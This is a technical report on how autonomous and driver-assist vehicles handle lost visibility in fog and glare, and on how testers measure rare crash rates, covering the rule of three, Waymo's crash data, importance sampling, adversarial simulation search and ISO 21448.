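A car stopped in a traffic lane is the hazard that this report began with, even though stopping feels like the safest response to lost visibility. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) relays Electrek's account of two such cases from October 2025, when Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona. Other vehicles struck both from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA verify that driver assistance was engaged, but the company redacted its descriptions of the crashes. Both crashes happened at night, and the article doesn't suggest that there was fog or establish why the cars stopped.

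In fog, the following driver has even less chance of stopping in time. Suppose a car has stopped where visibility is 50 metres. A driver who approaches at 65 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react has about 6 metres left to brake, and hits the stopped car at 61 mph.

The following driver can avoid a crash if the first car slows down but keeps moving fast enough. If the first car is still moving at 32 mph, the second closes in at only 33 mph and needs 38 of the 50 metres to match its speed. With the same reaction time, the following driver can avoid any car doing at least 25 mph, or at least 33 mph if the driver needs 2.5 seconds to react.

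Combined with the earlier limits, this means that in fog with 50 metres of visibility, a car with automatic braking can stop for an obstacle from up to 52 mph, and a slow-reacting driver behind can avoid hitting it if it stays above 33 mph. A car that relies on a human taking over in 2.5 seconds has to stay below 32 mph to stop in time, so no speed protects it in both directions. Automatic braking therefore makes it easier to choose a safe speed, though the exact limits depend on the assumptions, and a heavy lorry behind needs more room to brake.

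The car should therefore slow down early and gently, switch on its hazard lights, and keep moving until it can leave the road or reach a wide shoulder. In fog, the lights are visible from further away than the car's dark outline. They help less at sunset, when the driver behind is also looking into the sun.

If the camera loses all visibility, no speed is safe for long. The car still has its last view of the lane, and it needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 mph with automatic braking. If that view showed at least 75 metres of clear road, a car with no other working sensor can at least stop without hitting anything ahead. It should steer for the shoulder while braking, as long as it has a record of where the shoulder is.

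## Testing whether a system is safe enough in rare cases

A car that slows down in glare and can stop within the stretch of road that was last clearly visible should crash less often, but its developer still has to measure how often it fails. Crashes per mile, the obvious measure, works badly for rare events.

### How much crash-free driving proves

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is λ fatal crashes per mile and the crashes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

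e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a crash rate could be when no crashes have been observed. After a million miles without a crash, for example, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below three per million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to US road deaths. The rate for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

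The requirement has changed little since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which requires 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a preliminary national rate of 1.02 for that half-year, which would require 294 million. The required mileage rises as human drivers become safer, because a fleet then has to show that it matches a lower rate.

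These figures assume no deaths. Each death raises the requirement, as the table shows for the 2025 rate. The table treats deaths as independent events, although one crash can kill several people.

| Deaths observed | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 956 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.54 billion |

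*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes limits of this kind for zero to ten fatal crashes. It criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts, in earlier calculations that put the required distance at billions of miles. This criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from a binomial formula. It also matters little for RAND's larger figures. For instance, estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles, in which the fleet would have about 96 deaths, enough for the Gaussian approximation to work.

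### Waymo's record, and the miles in fog and glare

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the table's first row. But it still doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant comparison in its cities. It also advises against using the national average as a benchmark, since crash rates vary greatly from place to place.

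Waymo's evidence is strong for less severe crashes, which happen more often. The rates below are per million miles on city streets, excluding freeways, and count every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

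The first row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo calculates these results itself, but it uses legally required crash reports and peer-reviewed methods, and it publishes the data. The injury benchmark includes a correction for the estimated 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in the last row would still be about 74 per cent.

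The results are weaker for the type of crash in the sunset example. Waymo's cars were in 34 front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed, 41 per cent fewer than the expected 57. In some of these, another driver may have run into the Waymo, so the figure doesn't show how often a Waymo hits a stopped vehicle. The results also exclude freeways, the fast roads where lost visibility is most dangerous.

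Waymo's safety page doesn't show how many of the miles its cars drove were in glare, fog or dust. The human benchmark on the page is adjusted for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Local data reflect each city's weather only on average. If a fleet parked its cars whenever fog formed, its crash rate could fall without the cars getting any better at driving in fog.

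Suppose 1 per cent of Waymo's miles, or about 2.7 million, were in blinding glare or dense fog. Even with no serious crashes in those miles, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.1 per million miles, five times the human benchmark for all conditions. Injury crashes would be more informative. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have about ten in that distance. If Waymo had four or fewer, its rate would be below the benchmark with 95 per cent confidence. A fair comparison would also need the human rate in glare and fog, which is probably higher than the benchmark.

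Waymo also pools miles from many software and hardware versions, because separating them would make the results less certain. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but an older version's clean record doesn't establish a firm upper limit on the newest version's failure rate.

Testers can get more from the rule of three by counting encounters instead of miles. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle in blinding glare once every 100,000 miles. To have fewer than one such crash per billion miles, it must crash in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. Showing this would take 30,000 encounters without a crash, or 3 billion miles on the road. At ten runs a day, a test track would need 3,000 clear days. A simulator can do 30,000 runs much sooner, provided it passes the checks against real data described earlier.

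### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the overall crash rate by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in real driving, then weighting the results to match their true frequency. Testing only one kind of encounter doesn't give this overall rate.

Consider one-minute trials with the invented rates from earlier, and a crash that needs a blinding low sun (1 minute in 100), a stopped car in the lane (1 minute in 1,000) and a failure to brake (1 in 10 such encounters). If the sun and the stopped car are independent, the crash has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per trial. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the approximate number of plain trials needed to estimate a small probability p with a relative error ε:

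N ≈ 1/(p·ε²)

If the probability of a crash is p = 10⁻⁶ per trial, estimating it with a relative error of ε = 0.1 requires 10⁸ trials. They would produce about 100 crashes, and a count of 100 typically varies by about √100 = 10, or 10 per cent.

Now let the tester put a low sun in half of the trials and, independently, a stopped car in a fifth. The system still fails to brake in a tenth of the encounters, so a crash occurs in 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1 of 100 trials. Each crash gets a weight, which is the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the test:

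weight = (0.01/0.5) × (0.001/0.2) = 10⁻⁴

After 10,000 trials the tester has about 100 crashes. The estimate is the sum of their weights divided by the number of trials, or 100 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶. The error is again about 10 per cent, but this method uses a ten-thousandth as many trials.

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) state in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that any crash that is possible in real traffic must also be possible in the test. For example, if every trial had a low sun, the estimate would leave out all crashes in clear light.

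The weights also depend on knowing how often the conditions occur together. If stopped cars are five times as common in glare as they would be if the two were independent, the correct weight is 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the estimate above is too low by a factor of five. Running more trials would not reveal this error. Testers therefore need real driving data to measure how often rare conditions coincide, even if they can simulate those conditions.

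### How uneven weights and many variables spoil the estimate

In the worked case, every crash has the same weight. Suppose instead that 99 crashes have a weight of 10⁻⁴ and one has a weight of 10⁻², because the test made that type of crash only 100 times as frequent as in reality, instead of 10,000 times. That single crash supplies half of the estimate. If by chance it had not occurred, the estimate would have been half as large, and the tester could not have told from the results that anything was missing.

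A common formula shows how many equally weighted crashes such a set is worth:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the 100 crashes provide about as much information as four, so the relative error is around 50 per cent instead of 10.

More variables make the weights more uneven. A trial's weight is a product of ratios, one for each independent variable the tester changes, such as the sun's height, the speed of each car and the gap between cars. Suppose every ratio is either 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, which is a mild change. Each variable then multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04. With 10 variables, 10,000 trials are worth about 6,800 equally weighted ones. With 100 variables they are worth about 200, and with 400 they are worth less than one.

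Liu and Feng say this exponential growth is why most tests based on importance sampling cover only short scenes with few moving road users. A crash in glare can take longer to develop, for example when one driver brakes late, a second swerves and a third stops in the lane.

### Rare-event simulation in practice

In the worked case, the tester already knew which conditions to make more common, whereas O'Kelly and colleagues used an algorithm to find them. They simulated about 2 kilometres of a motorway in California, where the car under test was surrounded by five other vehicles controlled by models trained on recordings of real traffic. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run.

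Their algorithm, the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

1. Run a batch of simulations.
2. Select the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1 per cent.
3. Shift the starting positions, speeds and driving styles of the other vehicles towards those runs, taking into account how likely each run is in real traffic.
4. Repeat, then use the final settings for a new set of weighted trials.

The algorithm learned to box in the car under test and to make the vehicles behind it drive about 20 per cent faster. It also produced many sideswipes, because the team measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives lower values for contact at the side than at the front or rear. The choice of danger measure therefore affects which crashes a test finds.

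O'Kelly and colleagues report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as in plain simulation. They had about 500 variables, most of them describing driving style, so they had to limit how far the algorithm could move from real traffic to keep the weights usable. Sarkar and Czarnecki report a speed-up of about 10,000 times for a vehicle cutting in front of another. Their test varied only the cutting-in vehicle's speed and the gap it left, and a simple car-following rule controlled the car under test. Having fewer variables probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

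The comparison of dangerous events leaves out the runs used to learn where to look for them. For a lidar-based driving system, O'Kelly and colleagues used 500,000 runs to find the dangerous settings and another 100,000 for the importance-sampling estimate. At the strictest threshold, they estimated 19.8 events per million runs, with a standard error of 8.9. A plain simulation with 1.3 million runs gave 12.4, with a standard error of 3.1. By the usual square-root rule, 600,000 plain runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6, roughly half that of importance sampling with the same total number of runs.

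For a camera-based system, the learning took only about 20,000 runs and the estimate another 50,000, and the method performed better overall. The learning runs also matter less if a tester can reuse the settings for several software versions.

A second reason for caution is that, across the two systems, the importance-sampling estimate was lower than the plain one at seven of eight danger thresholds. Most of the differences could be due to chance, and the thresholds overlap, so they aren't independent checks. But the same pattern would appear if the algorithm had focused on some kinds of crash and sampled others too little. Testers should also run some plain simulations, which don't depend on the algorithm.

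Dense reinforcement learning, the University of Michigan method mentioned earlier, addresses the problem of long scenes. It trains simulated traffic only on safety-critical moments, with the aim of endangering the car under test. The software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward, which it receives for creating useful dangerous situations.

During a test, the other cars behave normally most of the time and dangerously at a few selected moments. Each moment of normal behaviour multiplies the drive's weight by 1, so a long drive with three altered moments has only three factors that can change its weight. This approach produces the speed-up of thousands of times that Mcity reports.

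Neither approach has directly shown how often a system fails in glare or fog. O'Kelly and colleagues' experiment varied the traffic but not the weather. In principle, a tester could add the sun's height, fog density and dirt on the windscreen as variables. For each one, the tester would need a realistic estimate of how often its values occur and a simulation that reproduces its effect on the sensors. Each added variable would also make the weights harder to control.

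### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

An adversarial search looks for scenarios in which the system crashes, regardless of how likely they are. It is a good way to find faults. Engineers can repair a fault as soon as they understand it, even if they don't know how often it occurs.

The number of crashes that such a search finds is a poor measure of safety, because 500 crashes may be slightly different versions of one weakness. O'Kelly and colleagues object that this kind of search doesn't show which crashes are likely. Their method also assigns each dangerous run a probability of occurring in real traffic, so engineers can fix the more likely failures first.

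A search can also return crashes that no driver could avoid. If it is allowed to place a pedestrian anywhere, it can make one step out 10 metres in front of a car at 65 mph. The car reaches that point in about a third of a second, before braking could have much effect, so the crash can't be used to judge the quality of the driving software.

To sort out such cases, a tester can put a model of a good driver in the same situation. Waymo uses one that represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. If this model avoids the crash and the system under test doesn't, the system has room for improvement.

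Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The scenarios are plausible because they are based on real crashes, but this is the company's own study and covers only one city.

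The test must let the model driver act before the hazard appears. A car travelling at 100 km/h cannot avoid a stopped car that emerges from glare 40 metres ahead, but a careful driver might already have slowed to 60 km/h. If every simulation begins at full speed, the tester will classify the crash as unavoidable and miss the system's mistake of driving too fast for the visibility.

Repairs can also make test results misleading. Once engineers have fixed the failures found in a search, the system will do well on those scenarios even if it still fails in similar ones. Engineers can reuse the old scenarios to check that a fault hasn't returned, but they need new trials to estimate the repaired system's failure rate.

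### Hazards that nobody has listed

Importance sampling can estimate only the risks that the simulator contains. ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that can arise without a broken part, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see into the sun. The standard separates scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazards, the developer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also search for unknown hazards and provide evidence that the risk from those it hasn't found is low enough.

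A stopped car in glare is now a known hazard, so a developer can test it directly. Unknown hazards need a different kind of evidence. One tool is the Good–Turing estimate:

share of future events that will be of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of events seen

If a company has recorded 10,000 dangerous events and 120 types have occurred exactly once, about 1.2 per cent of future dangerous events will be of a type it hasn't seen. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its events, and on future driving being similar to past driving. It also leaves out events the company never noticed, such as a near miss in glare that triggered no recording.

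Testers report a shortage of varied cases. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and then asked some of them open-ended questions. A lack of diverse corner cases came up in 58.9 per cent of the follow-up responses, and the concern that simulation may not fully capture real conditions came up in 50.7 per cent. One respondent wanted cases such as a black animal crossing in front of a fast car in heavy fog at night.

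It is unclear what the first percentage is based on. It matches 43 of 73 responses, not a share of all 100 participants, but the survey describes 27 follow-up participants. The team also recruited people through its own contacts and from public addresses on the software platform GitHub, and 59 per cent worked at research institutes. The survey is therefore better evidence that testers know the problem than of how many companies have it.

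Regulators address the problem partly by requiring certain functions. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to have strategies for detecting conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensating for them, for example by slowing down or preventing the system from switching on. Having such a strategy does not show how often it works in dense fog. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards, as it is doing with FSD. An assessor there may have to judge a company's safety claim before there are enough crashes to test it.

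### Questions to ask about a safety claim

Suppose a company announces that its car completed 50,000 simulated drives in low sun without a crash. By the rule of three, the crash probability per drive is below 0.006 per cent, if the drives are independent and realistic. An assessor should ask:

- **How many drives contained a hazard?** If only 500 had a stopped car in the glare, the upper bound for that encounter is 0.6 per cent, a hundred times higher.
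- **How different were the drives?** Five hundred versions of five streets provide much less evidence than 500 separate places.
- **Which system did the company test?** The software, cameras and windscreen should match those on the road. Results from an older version need a reason why they still apply.
- **How often did the car brake needlessly?** One respondent in the survey pointed out that a car can achieve a low collision rate by braking hard so often that it risks rear-end crashes.
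- **Where do the real-world frequencies come from?** The company should show how the estimate changes if glare and blocked lanes coincide five times as often as it assumed.
- **How much of the estimate comes from a few trials?** The company should report the largest weights and the effective number of crashes. If it found no crashes at all, it should show that the test could have produced some, for example by running a deliberately weakened system.
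- **Which crashes did the company exclude as unavoidable?** The assessor should check whether a driver who slowed down on entering the glare could have avoided them.
- **What is the human comparison?** As with the Tesla crashes, it should be attentive drivers on similar roads in similar light, not an average over all conditions.
- **When did the company choose the pass mark?** If it ran several tests and published only the best, the 95 per cent confidence no longer holds. With 20 independent tests of a system that exactly meets the limit, the chance that at least one wrongly shows it to be safer is about 64 per cent.
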